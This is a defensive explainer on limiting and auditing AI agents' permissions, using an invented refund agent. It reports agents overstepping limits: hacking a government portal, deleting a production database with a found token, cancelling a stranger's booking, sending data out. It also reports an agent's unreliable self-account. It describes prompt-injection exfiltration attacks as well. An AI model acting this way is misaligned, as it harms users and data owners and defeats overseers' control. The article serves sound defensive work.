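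OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. The agency had to confirm and repair the weakness and investigate what had happened, while the government set up a taskforce and a review. Much of that work would have been necessary whatever the agent had read. Albanese later described the hack as minor. His government still accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although the agent had broken no current law.

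The agent also created a small test file on the server, so the case wasn't purely one of reading. But nobody has reported damage from that file, and the main harm was that an outsider had been inside a government system for reasons its owners did not yet understand. The case also shows why permission to "read public websites" is risky, because in practice it lets an agent send a site any request the site will accept, including requests its owners never meant to allow.

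### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can let an attacker steal what an agent can read. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by fetching the private data and sending it out.

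A tool for reading web pages can also send data out, even if it is described as read-only, because a web address can itself contain data. If an agent requests an image from an attacker's site and the image's address ends in a customer's phone number, the attacker can read the number in the site's records. A link in the agent's answer can leak data in the same way if the user clicks on it.

One tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that could read strangers' public comments, open private code and publish proposed changes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) describes another case, in which the security firm PromptArmor hid an instruction in tiny type on a web page about integrating software. Google's coding agent Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious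 site in a browser.

Many companies sell filters that try to detect such instructions. Willison distrusts them, partly because catching 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once.

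Of the three, the agent's ability to send data out is the easiest to remove, since nothing in the investigation requires it to contact an unknown server. The shop's agent needs private data, because refund records are private. Untrusted content is difficult to exclude. Even if the agent never opens a complaint, the error logs may contain whatever a customer typed into a form. Willison notes that software companies have usually fixed attacks of this kind by closing the route through which the data left.

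Closing that route also protects against leaks that involve no attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI, which was reviewing its models' own misbehaviour, disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services when they shouldn't have. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026) quotes the company as finding 53 cases involving images that people had uploaded. Removing untrusted content does little to stop an agent from posting private files on its own initiative.

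Guidance published the same month by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, also recommends that no single component have all three capabilities. Even when the capabilities are split between two agents, a planted instruction can travel from one to the other in a summary. If one agent reads complaints and another has the order data and an email account, the first should pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list.

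Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises the guidance from Rittenhouse and Johnson. They also want companies to limit each query to what the user may see, and to filter the results before the model receives them, instead of relying on instructions in its prompt, because a model cannot reveal a card number it never received.

They also propose that companies measure "attack surface minutes", or how long a weakness stays open to attackers. When something goes wrong, software should revoke the agent's credentials, block its connections, disable its tools and restrict its data, all at once. This is sensible, but Help Net Security observes that agents act in milliseconds while the measure is in minutes. A single request could send the details of all 90 of the shop's refunds outside the company, and containment could then only limit further leaks.

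### A database role for the refund investigation

The shop can now turn its list of permissions into settings. The first six lines below are for the database, and the last is for the machine that runs the agent's software.

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Log in through a new role with no administrative rights | Getting round the row filter, or reading the database's own store of passwords |
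| Allow reading of the orders, payments and refunds tables, and nothing else | Changing any table directly, or reading the other 37 |
| Within those tables, show only the 14 permitted columns, which exclude card numbers | Leaking card numbers, email addresses or delivery addresses |
| Show only refunds attempted last Monday to Sunday, with their orders and payments | Reading years of customers' history |
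| Allow no calls to the shop's stored functions | Changing data through a function that has its owner's rights |
| Cancel any query after five seconds | Slowing the live shop |
| Block all outbound connections except to approved addresses | Sending data to an attacker, or using a stray password elsewhere |

The row filter should select refunds by date, then show the orders and payments that belong to them. A customer who asked for a refund last Tuesday may have placed the order a month ago, so filtering by order date would hide many of the orders the agent needs. The filter should also use fixed dates. The database leaves out hidden rows without giving an error, so somebody should tell the agent about the filter. Otherwise it may report that no refunds failed before Monday.

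This filter also limits aggregation, because the agent can never collect more than 90 refunds, however many queries it runs. The badly written query that would have produced 48 billion pairs now produces at most 8,100, although the database may still have to search the full tables to find the right rows.

The time limit also needs to be enforced from outside the role. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give a role a default limit of five seconds, but a query can change it for the rest of the session. Datadog Security Labs described how one user of Anthropic's old tool could set the limit to a millisecond and make other users' queries fail. The shop should therefore have a separate program, under a different account, cancel slow queries. Running the agent against a replica would protect the checkout even if that program failed.

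The list of approved network addresses should be short. It has to include the database and, if another company hosts the model, that company's servers, which will receive everything the agent reads. The manager's screen needs restricting too. If it displays images from the agent's answers, her browser will contact whatever server the image address points to, and the agent's firewall can't block that request. Showing the answers as plain text, without images or clickable links, prevents this.

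Before connecting the agent, someone at the shop should test the role on a copy of the database. They should log in with the agent's credential, without going through the tool, and try to edit a refund, create a table, call a stored function, read a card number and look up a refund from last month. The database should refuse the first four and return no rows for the last. If an edit succeeds with a direct login but fails through the tool, the role is not read-only, and the shop is relying on the tool's code to block every write.

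## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A database role limits what an agent can do with one login, but not what it can do with other credentials it may find. In April 2026, an agent used one of those to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

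This seems to be the deletion that *Options, Not Clicks* cites. Railway later recovered the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab says it did offer narrower tokens, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The ones he describes for this kind of work are limited to one workspace, project or environment. He mentions no limit on what they can do there, so a token created to manage the production domains could presumably have deleted the production volume too.

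When people online accused Crane of giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. A blast radius estimate has to count any token within the agent's reach among its permissions, whether the agent was given the token or found it.

### The path of one call

A safer design keeps credentials away from the agent and has separate software decide when to use them. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe one such design, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement. At the invented shop, with a few details added, a call to read last week's failed refunds might go like this:

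1. The model proposes a call to read the status, amount and error code of each refund.
2. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity and the name of the manager it is working for. The model doesn't write this part, so it cannot pose as another agent with looser rules.
3. The enforcement point compares the call with the rules for that agent. If no rule allows the call, it goes no further.
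4. If a rule allows it, the enforcement point fetches a database credential that expires after five minutes and adds it to the request. The model never sees the credential.
5. The database checks the request against its own role and returns the rows.
6. The enforcement point removes anything the agent shouldn't receive, such as a card number that a customer typed into the wrong box, and passes the rest to the model.

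The agent needs its own identity because the shop wants different rules for the agent and the manager. If both used her login, the database could not apply different rules to them. The agent's credential is short-lived, so a thief would have only minutes to use it if it leaked. The PocketOS token, by contrast, was long-lived and stored on a user's machine.

None of these controls help if the agent can bypass them. Railway had already built safer tools for agents, but the PocketOS agent called an older interface directly instead. The shop should block every network connection from the agent's machine to the database, so that only the enforcement point can reach it. Millstone and colleagues point out that a tool hidden from the agent's list may still work if the agent calls it, so hiding tools isn't enough.

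In the last step, removing a whole column reliably keeps its values out of that reply, but searching free text for things that look like secrets will miss some.

A refused call also gets a reply, and designers disagree about what it should contain. Millstone and colleagues return a bare failure, so that the agent learns nothing about the rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), covered in more detail below, gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. That helps an honest agent finish its task. But the PocketOS agent also tried something else when it met an obstacle, so the advice is safe only if the alternatives go through the same check.

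### Why a system prompt cannot do this work

The system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. The PocketOS agent had safety rules from both Cursor, the coding tool it ran in, and the company's own project settings. When asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover storage volumes, so the model had to judge whether it applied.

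A rule in a prompt relies on the model to judge whether an action is allowed. Millstone and colleagues object that this makes the model police itself while it reads untrusted text. If an attacker persuades the model to take a forbidden action, the rule gives no further protection. They add that a model's refusals in conversation don't reliably predict whether it will refuse to make the corresponding tool call.

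An enforcement point checks a tool's name and the values passed to it, not the text an attacker used to persuade the model. The same call under the same rules and conditions always gets the same decision. Crane similarly concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

### Why the check must run on every call

The system should check permissions each time the agent acts, not only when it starts. A single start-up check would take less work and can establish which agent is running and which tools it may use, but it can't verify the recipient of a payment the agent hasn't proposed yet or detect that a permission has since expired.

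Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, measured how much each kind of check contributes. They collected 285 tool calls that an enforcement point should refuse and added conditions one at a time:

| What the enforcement point checks | Unauthorised calls it lets through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 254 of 285 (89%) |
| Also where sensitive values came from | 231 (81%) |
| Also whether the task has reached the right stage | 118 (41%) |
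| Also whether the permission has any uses left | 5 (2%) |

Only the first of these could run at start-up. The percentages depend on the mix of calls, many of which the researchers created to test the last two conditions. Even so, a list of approved tools stopped few of the bad calls, because most of them used an approved tool. None of the four versions refused a legitimate call in the test.

### A rule for the refund agent

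The rule below covers the agent's access to the three tables. The dates are fixed, for the reasons given earlier.

```
Start with REFUSE.

Change to ALLOW only if all of these are true:
    the agent is "refund-investigator"
    it is working for a support manager
    the tool is "read_table"
    the table is orders, payments or refunds
    every requested column is on the list of 14
    the time is before 18:00 on Friday 9 October 2026

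Before sending an allowed call:
    limit it to refunds attempted from 28 September
    to 4 October 2026, with their orders and payments

If any check cannot run, REFUSE.
```

A second rule would cover the error logs. Neither rule covers paying refunds, so the enforcement point refuses any attempt to pay one. The final line extends the principle of fail-safe defaults to breakdowns, such as when the enforcement point cannot load its rules or identify the caller.

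The rule depends on the agent supplying the table and the columns as separate values. If the tool accepted any database query as text, the enforcement point would have to work out what the query would do, and the supposedly read-only tools in the previous section failed to do that. The agent can't write complex queries this way, but there are at most 90 refunds, so it can read the rows and match them up itself.

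The shop can write these rules in an existing language such as Cedar, which Millstone and colleagues used for theirs. Software can check Cedar rules for conflicts and for rules that never take effect. In any language, the agent must not be able to edit the file that contains the rules.

### When the service has no check of its own

The fifth step, the service's own check, is the only one that protects a service from other people's agents. It was missing in the Australian gym case of August 2026, in which an assistant removed another customer from a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the user had asked to be moved up the list, and that the assistant found the booking system let customers cancel each other's reservations.

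An enforcement point on the user's side might not have prevented this. A call to cancel a reservation looks ordinary, and a rule can catch a wrongful cancellation only by checking whose reservation it is. The user could have limited his assistant to a list of his own bookings, but few people would think of it. The gym had the information and was in the best position to check.

The Australian Signals Directorate responded by advising companies with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. The advice on authentication doesn't quite address the flaw. Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorisation, as Surapani and colleagues define it, determines whether that caller may do what they ask. According to Axios, the gym lacked authorisation checks, so a stronger password would have made no difference.

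Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Services often put their safeguards in the interface people use, which agents can bypass by calling the API directly.

The shop's payment service should therefore make its own checks even on calls the enforcement point has allowed. For example, it should refuse to refund a payment twice or to refund more than the customer paid.

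### The standards in plain words

Companies can use OAuth, the basic standard for these credentials, instead of designing their own. A user logs in to a service and agrees to let a program act for them, and the service's authorisation server issues the program a token. The program presents the token with each request. The token lists the permissions granted, called scopes, as short labels such as "refunds.read", which rarely specify details like the amount.

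Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets an agent act for a user under its own identity. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for the manager and one for the agent, and receives a new token that identifies the agent as acting for the manager. The new token can also carry fewer permissions than the originals and work at only one service. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager. The shop should avoid this because the payment service could not distinguish the manager's requests from her agent's.

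Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, replace the label with a structured description of what the token permits. For one of the 12 refunds, the description might specify the action (refund), the payment (number 1187) and the amount ($48). A service that understands the description can refuse a refund of $49. As with PAuth, a person can approve the exact refund.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to authorize access to tools on remote servers. The agent's software must obtain a token issued for the specific tool server. Since June 2025, the protocol has required the server to reject tokens issued for any other recipient, and the server may not pass the agent's token on to the services behind it. This helps keep the tool server from becoming a confused deputy. However, OAuth authorization is optional in MCP, and it doesn't apply to tools running on the user's machine, which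 typically take their credentials from local settings.

Railway's own MCP server is an example of enforcing permissions outside the model. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach. Tokens are short-lived and never saved to disk, which would have removed the token the PocketOS agent found. The server also offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse one of them, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

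Millstone and colleagues identify a gap in all these standards, which work only when the authorisation server knows what job the agent is doing and every service behind it can enforce the details. Often neither is true. A valid token may let the agent read two projects when the user asked about only one, and the service will accept both requests.

NIST, the US standards agency, may eventually publish practical guidance on combining these controls. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from its applied cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still describes only a potential project. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now mostly uses in place of AI.) The centre has released a concept paper and a summary of the comments it received, and is still taking comments with no closing date. It has not settled the project's scope or decided whether to build a demonstration.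 For now, companies have to work out their own designs.

### Passing permissions to a sub-agent

An agent may hand part of its job to another agent, known as a sub-agent. The rule is that a sub-agent's scope must be a subset of its parent's:

S(sub-agent) ⊆ S(parent)

Suppose the shop's agent uses a sub-agent to search the error logs. The sub-agent can read seven days of logs but no database tables. If a customer has planted an instruction in the logs to look up other people's orders, the sub-agent cannot carry it out.

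The sub-agent also needs its own identity. The system Millstone and colleagues describe can apply the right rules to a sub-agent's call only if the platform attaches the identity of the agent that made it. If the platform attaches the parent's identity instead, the sub-agent gets all of the parent's permissions.

Under the token exchange standard, the log reader's token can record that the log reader is acting for the manager and received the job from the support agent. Anyone who later reads the record can trace the call back to a person. But under the standard, services should base their decision on the user and the latest agent, and treat earlier names as information only. A service will therefore not detect that a sub-agent has more authority than its parent, so the authorisation server has to enforce the subset rule when it issues the token.

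The subset rule isn't quite enough when a permission can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose the manager approves the 12 refunds and the agent passes that permission to two sub-agents. Each sub-agent holds a subset of the parent's scope, but if both issue all 12 refunds, the shop pays $1,280 instead of $640. ToolFence avoids this by keeping one shared count for all the agents and reserving a use before each call.

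Narrow scopes don't stop a planted instruction from travelling between agents in a summary. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where information came from. When the log reader returns text from the logs to the manager that gave it authority, only the manager's own scope limits what happens next.

### Three systems and their results

Progent turns the rule that joins the two tiers into working software. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the list and blocks anything no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new list. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, the software accepts a new list P′ automatically only when:

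A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program for settling logical questions, makes the comparison. A list that drops nine permissions and adds one fails the test, so it needs approval. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs wider permissions. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the permission to messages addressed to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, sending the email would require widening the permissions again, which the approver can refuse.

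ToolFence checks more closely where the values in a tool call come from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, and a planted instruction changes the recipient. The tool and the amount are both correct, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through. ToolFence allows only one payment, and the recipient must come from the user's request or a source the request identifies. In one test, removing these checks on values raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

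ToolFence breaks the rule that only people may widen an agent's permissions. When the agent needs a permission it lacks, a second model decides whether to grant it. Removing this step cut the share of tasks agents completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, but barely changed the share of attacks that succeeded (from 5.1% to 4.8%). This is a fair argument for widening permissions automatically, although it comes from one model and one benchmark.

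In the third system, from Millstone and colleagues, the owner of the data limits what any agent may do, and a second set of rules can only tighten those limits for a particular agent. The system can allow a call, refuse it or hold it for a decision elsewhere. It can also shrink a request before sending it and remove parts of the reply.

The table gives the main results. For the first two systems, the third column shows the share of attacks that succeeded. For out-of-band enforcement, it shows the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through.

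| System | Test | Failures without it → with it | Tasks completed without it → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: office, banking and travel tasks | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB: ten kinds of agent | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence | ASB, including false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
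| ToolFence | AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| Out-of-band enforcement | Imitations of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

The systems cannot be ranked from these rows because their tests differed. Progent's tests used GPT-4o, while the ToolFence results shown here used Qwen3-max and different attacks. The third system was tested on different tasks.

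Progent's figures come from a setting that automatically approved every widening of permissions, to imitate a careless user, so they include no benefit from the human tier. The first list of rules, with no later changes, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first list and every widening, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were widenings, so the reviewer had few to consider. The narrow starting scope seems to have blocked most attacks, and human review blocked the rest, at least with a reviewer who was paying attention.

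The fall in completed tasks under out-of-band enforcement overstates the loss, because many of the tasks that agents completed without it also exposed protected data. With enforcement, the share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 35.2. The headline drop in failures shrinks to 41.2 points when each group of tasks has equal weight. Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the system, and they tested a simplified one. Their trials did not cover the production controls on writing data or the process for human approval, so the results apply more to the shop's investigation than to its refunds.

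The added delay seems tolerable. On 200 AgentDojo tasks, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, 1.63 times as long. CaMeL, a stricter design that converts the whole task into a program before running it, took 12.95 times as long as an unprotected agent. ToolFence adds less delay because most of its calls need no second model. Progent also calls a model to update its rules, so it must add some delay, but its main results don't include a figure for this. Fixed rules like the shop's need no model, so they should be faster.

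### What an enforcement point cannot stop

An enforcement point can't stop an agent from using a permitted call harmfully. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. The agent's task is to buy a product, so its permissions allow the purchase. At the invented shop, a customer might plant text in the error logs that makes a successful refund look like a failed one. The agent would then propose 13 refunds instead of 12. The enforcement point wouldn't block this because the agent would have made only permitted reads, but the manager could still catch the mistake.

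AgentLAB tests a version of this attack that spreads the instruction over several records so that the harmful step looks like a normal part of the job. ToolFence still let through 29.4% of these attacks. Li and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the second model, which can be misled into treating a broad new permission as necessary for the task. This is the strongest evidence in their results for sending such requests to a person, although the same records might mislead a person too.

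Checking where a value came from does not catch a bad value that the user supplied. In the earlier test, all five unauthorised calls that passed every check came from one task. The user's own request in that task gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the payment matched the request exactly.

An agent can also infer protected information from replies that contain none of it. In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, four answers included an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other data. In another trial, the agent inferred information about hidden records from the number of rows returned. The shop's agent could do the same by repeatedly asking how many refunds match a description. Smaller datasets make this less useful, as they do for other kinds of aggregation.

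Finally, an enforcement point applies a rule even if the rule is wrong. If somebody adds the customers table to the refund agent's rule by mistake, the agent's requests to read that table will pass every check. Because nothing is refused, the shop can discover the error only by reviewing the rules or the record of what the agent did.

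## Recording what the agent did and under whose authority

Suppose somebody at the shop adds the customers table to the refund agent's rule by mistake, and two weeks later a customer complains that a stranger has her address. The manager has to find out whether the agent read it, who the agent was working for, and who gave it access. Microsoft advises companies to keep records that quickly establish "what happened, under what authority, and what changed". A debugging log may list every call but not who authorised it.

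### From questions to fields

The questions an investigator will ask determine what each entry has to contain:

| Question | What the entry needs |
|---|---|
| What did the agent try to do? | The tool and its arguments, as the model proposed them |
| What actually ran? | The request as the enforcement point sent it, with the time |
| Which agent was it? | The agent's own identity and the version of its software |
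| For whom? | The person who set the job, any agents in between, and a job number that every system involved also records |
| Under which permission? | The rule and its version, the decision, and the reason for it |
| Who granted the permission? | The approver, the time, and the text they saw when approving |
| What changed? | The reply or error from the service, and any data it altered |

Most of these fields come from lists by Microsoft and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026). The log needs separate fields for the proposed call and the call that ran because the enforcement point may narrow a request before sending it. Drills in which staff reconstruct an event from the log alone will show which fields are missing.

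Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They consider a call that has a valid credential but cannot be traced to a sponsor more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

The checkpoint needs to log refused calls too, because they never reach the database and so don't appear in its log. An agent that requests the customers table five times in a minute may be following a planted instruction, even if every request is refused. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a similar checkpoint, records every refusal and the evidence for it, though its evaluation is still only planned.

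The log also needs an entry for every change of permission, including expiries and permissions the agent gives up. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a call was within the agent's scope when it was made. An investigator can start from P(0) and apply each logged change in order to work out P(t) for any moment. A program can also check the rule that joins the two tiers by searching the log every night for any widening of permissions with no person's name on it.

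If a permission can be used only a limited number of times, the log should count each use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research showing that an agent can use one approval several times if it retries a step or resumes after a crash.

An entry for one of the agent's refund queries might look like this, with every value invented:

```
Entry            4182
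Time             5 October 2026, 10:14:07
Job              RF-31: find out why refunds failed last week
Agent            refund-investigator, version 12
Working for      staff member 22, support manager
Permission       rule 7, version 3, until 9 October 18:00
Granted by       staff member 5, database administrator
                 (entry 4107, 5 October 09:31)
Call proposed    read_table: refunds
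                 columns: status, amount, error_code
Decision         ALLOW: all conditions of rule 7 met
Call sent        as proposed, limited to refunds attempted
                 28 September to 4 October 2026
Reply            90 rows, hash 5be0...91c4
Changed          nothing
Previous hash    c27a...08fd
This hash        71d3...e6b9
```

A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code. The entry doesn't contain the 90 rows, but the shop can check a later copy of them against the hash.

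Separate fields make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the entry that recorded a particular safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the queries themselves, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than their plain log.

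### Why the agent can't keep its own record

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the software around the model writes every log entry. Having the agent report its own actions would be simpler, but they point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The PocketOS agent's confession was this kind of unreliable self-report. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's responses looks like an audit trail but is useless to investigators.

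Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave out the reasoning text that a model produces before it proposes a call. This text varies between models and may contain private data, and some providers may forbid customers to log it. However, it might show which sentence in a complaint prompted the agent to act. The shop can recover some of that evidence by recording which documents the agent had read before each call.

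The agent must also have no write access to the log. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could erase its traces, and an honest one might delete old entries to free up disk space. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the enforcement point and its log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The log should also be append-only, which means that the enforcement point can add entries but cannot change or remove them. Only the human tier should be able to delete entries.

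Even a well-protected log covers only the calls that pass through the enforcement point. Kodathala connected two agent programs to an external enforcement point but left their built-in tools for files, commands and the web switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action, so the enforcement point neither checked nor recorded it. The shop can find such gaps by comparing this log with the database's own. Any agent query that appears only in the database's log bypassed the enforcement point.

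A log of tool calls can also miss the origin of a mistake. Shah and Kathrotia made 240 test runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as the loss of a user's instruction when the software shortened a long conversation. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. Fuller records, which also covered what the agent read, saved to memory and passed to other agents, revealed 98.3%. The researchers designed these records to catch the kinds of fault they planted, so the difference is probably smaller in practice. The refund investigation is short and needs no memory of earlier jobs, so a log of calls and replies should be nearly enough for it.

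### Making alterations detectable

Somebody who controls the logging machine could still alter the log. Hash chaining doesn't prevent this, but it makes the alteration detectable. Each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth event, hₙ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The systems described here use SHA-256 for H, but a toy version is enough to show the idea. In the toy version, each event is the number of rows the agent read. The next hash is the last three digits of the number you get by multiplying the previous hash by 7 and adding the number of rows. The starting value is 100.

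Suppose the agent reads 90 refunds, 90 payments and 340 log lines. Afterwards, somebody changes the second entry from 90 rows to 12.

| Entry | Rows read | Recorded hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 790 | 790 |
| 2 | 90, changed to 12 | 620 | 542 |
| 3 | 340 | 680 | 134 |

The second entry no longer matches its recorded hash. If the forger replaces 620 with 542, the second entry passes, but the third fails, because 680 depends on 620. In the toy version, the forger could instead claim that the agent read 1,090 payments, which also gives 620. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second event with the same hash.

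However, a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards, which makes the log consistent again, with a final hash of 134. Only a copy of the original final hash, 680, stored where the forger can't reach it, exposes the change.

Even a clumsy forger can change the last entry without being detected. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking a plain hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. Both misses were at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness when somebody deletes entries from the end, since nothing records how long the chain should be. The copy stored elsewhere should therefore include the entry number as well as the hash.

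An intruder can rewrite any log entries made since the hash was last copied. If the agent makes 2 calls a second and the shop copies the hash every 100 entries, that is at most 50 seconds of activity. The copies should go into storage that can't be overwritten, under a different account. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries, but say that write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The blockchain is meant for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when a company keeps the log entirely within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company. A customer suing the shop would have reason to ask for a hash held by somebody else.

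Hashes cannot restore an altered entry, so the shop also needs a second copy of the log. A hash also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, so nobody should rely on what the logging machine records after an intruder takes control of it.

### A system that checks, holds and records

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record of the decision. The software pauses the call, extracts all the text from its arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks, such as a destructive command added to a database query. It then applies the company's rules, blocking calls that break a rule and letting low- and medium-risk calls go ahead. For a high-risk call, the agent waits up to five minutes while a person reviews the tool, the arguments and the warning signs. Each log entry is digitally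 signed with a key specific to the agent and belongs to a hash chain. The log also includes the details of any human review.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, as a common kind of attack does. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

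The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks themselves from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss new variants. They measured blocking, delay and false alarms, but not how well the log withstands tampering or helps an investigator. *Auditable Agents* (2026) concludes only that such checks and records are feasible without much delay, which seems right.

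The part of AEGIS that intercepts calls runs inside the agent's own program, and a call that bypasses it is neither checked nor logged. Kodathala's separate machine is safer in this respect, provided the agent has no other route to its tools. Similarly, signatures prove little if the agent can get the signing key.

### How much happens before anyone notices

A complete log doesn't stop an agent. The number of calls it makes after something goes wrong is:

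calls = calls per second × seconds until it stops

An agent that makes 2 calls a second will have made 1,200 calls if it is stopped after 10 minutes. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut off access. If nobody looks at the log for 16 hours, the agent will have made 115,200 calls.

The cost of those calls depends on the agent's permissions. The 12 proposed refunds average $53.33. If the agent had a standing permission to pay refunds of that size, 1,200 calls would cost the shop $64,000. With a just-in-time permission for only those 12 payments, the loss could not exceed $640, however slowly people reacted. A speed limit helps only if it is strict. AEGIS's limit of 100 calls a minute per agent still allows each agent 1,000 calls in 10 minutes.

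Only software can react within seconds. A program that checks the log once a second will find an obvious breach an average of half a second after it happens. By then the agent will have made about one more call.

Such a program may need to compare agents with one another. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a different system, also called AEGIS, for agents on high-performance computers. In a small test of four attacks, software that analysed each agent separately missed all four because every agent looked plausible by itself. The system that also checked for links between agents caught all four.

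### Which alerts should narrow the agent's scope

Software may narrow an agent's scope without a person's approval, so an alert can take effect immediately. But a mistaken cut stops useful work until a person reverses it, and a customer who knew what triggered the alert could plant text that shuts the agent down. Automatic narrowing is therefore best for events that have almost no innocent explanation or that could do serious harm before a person responds.

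| What the software detects | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to change its own permissions or the log | Withdraw all its permissions |
| The agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it | Withdraw all its permissions and cancel that credential |
| A query returns more than 90 refunds, so the row filter has failed | Withdraw access to the three tables |
| The agent tries to use an approval more often than it allows | Withdraw the permission to pay |
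| The log stops accepting entries, or a hash doesn't match | Refuse every call |
| The agent keeps asking for a table outside its scope | Pause the job and tell the manager |
| The agent's calls look unlike those in earlier runs | Tell a person, but withdraw nothing |

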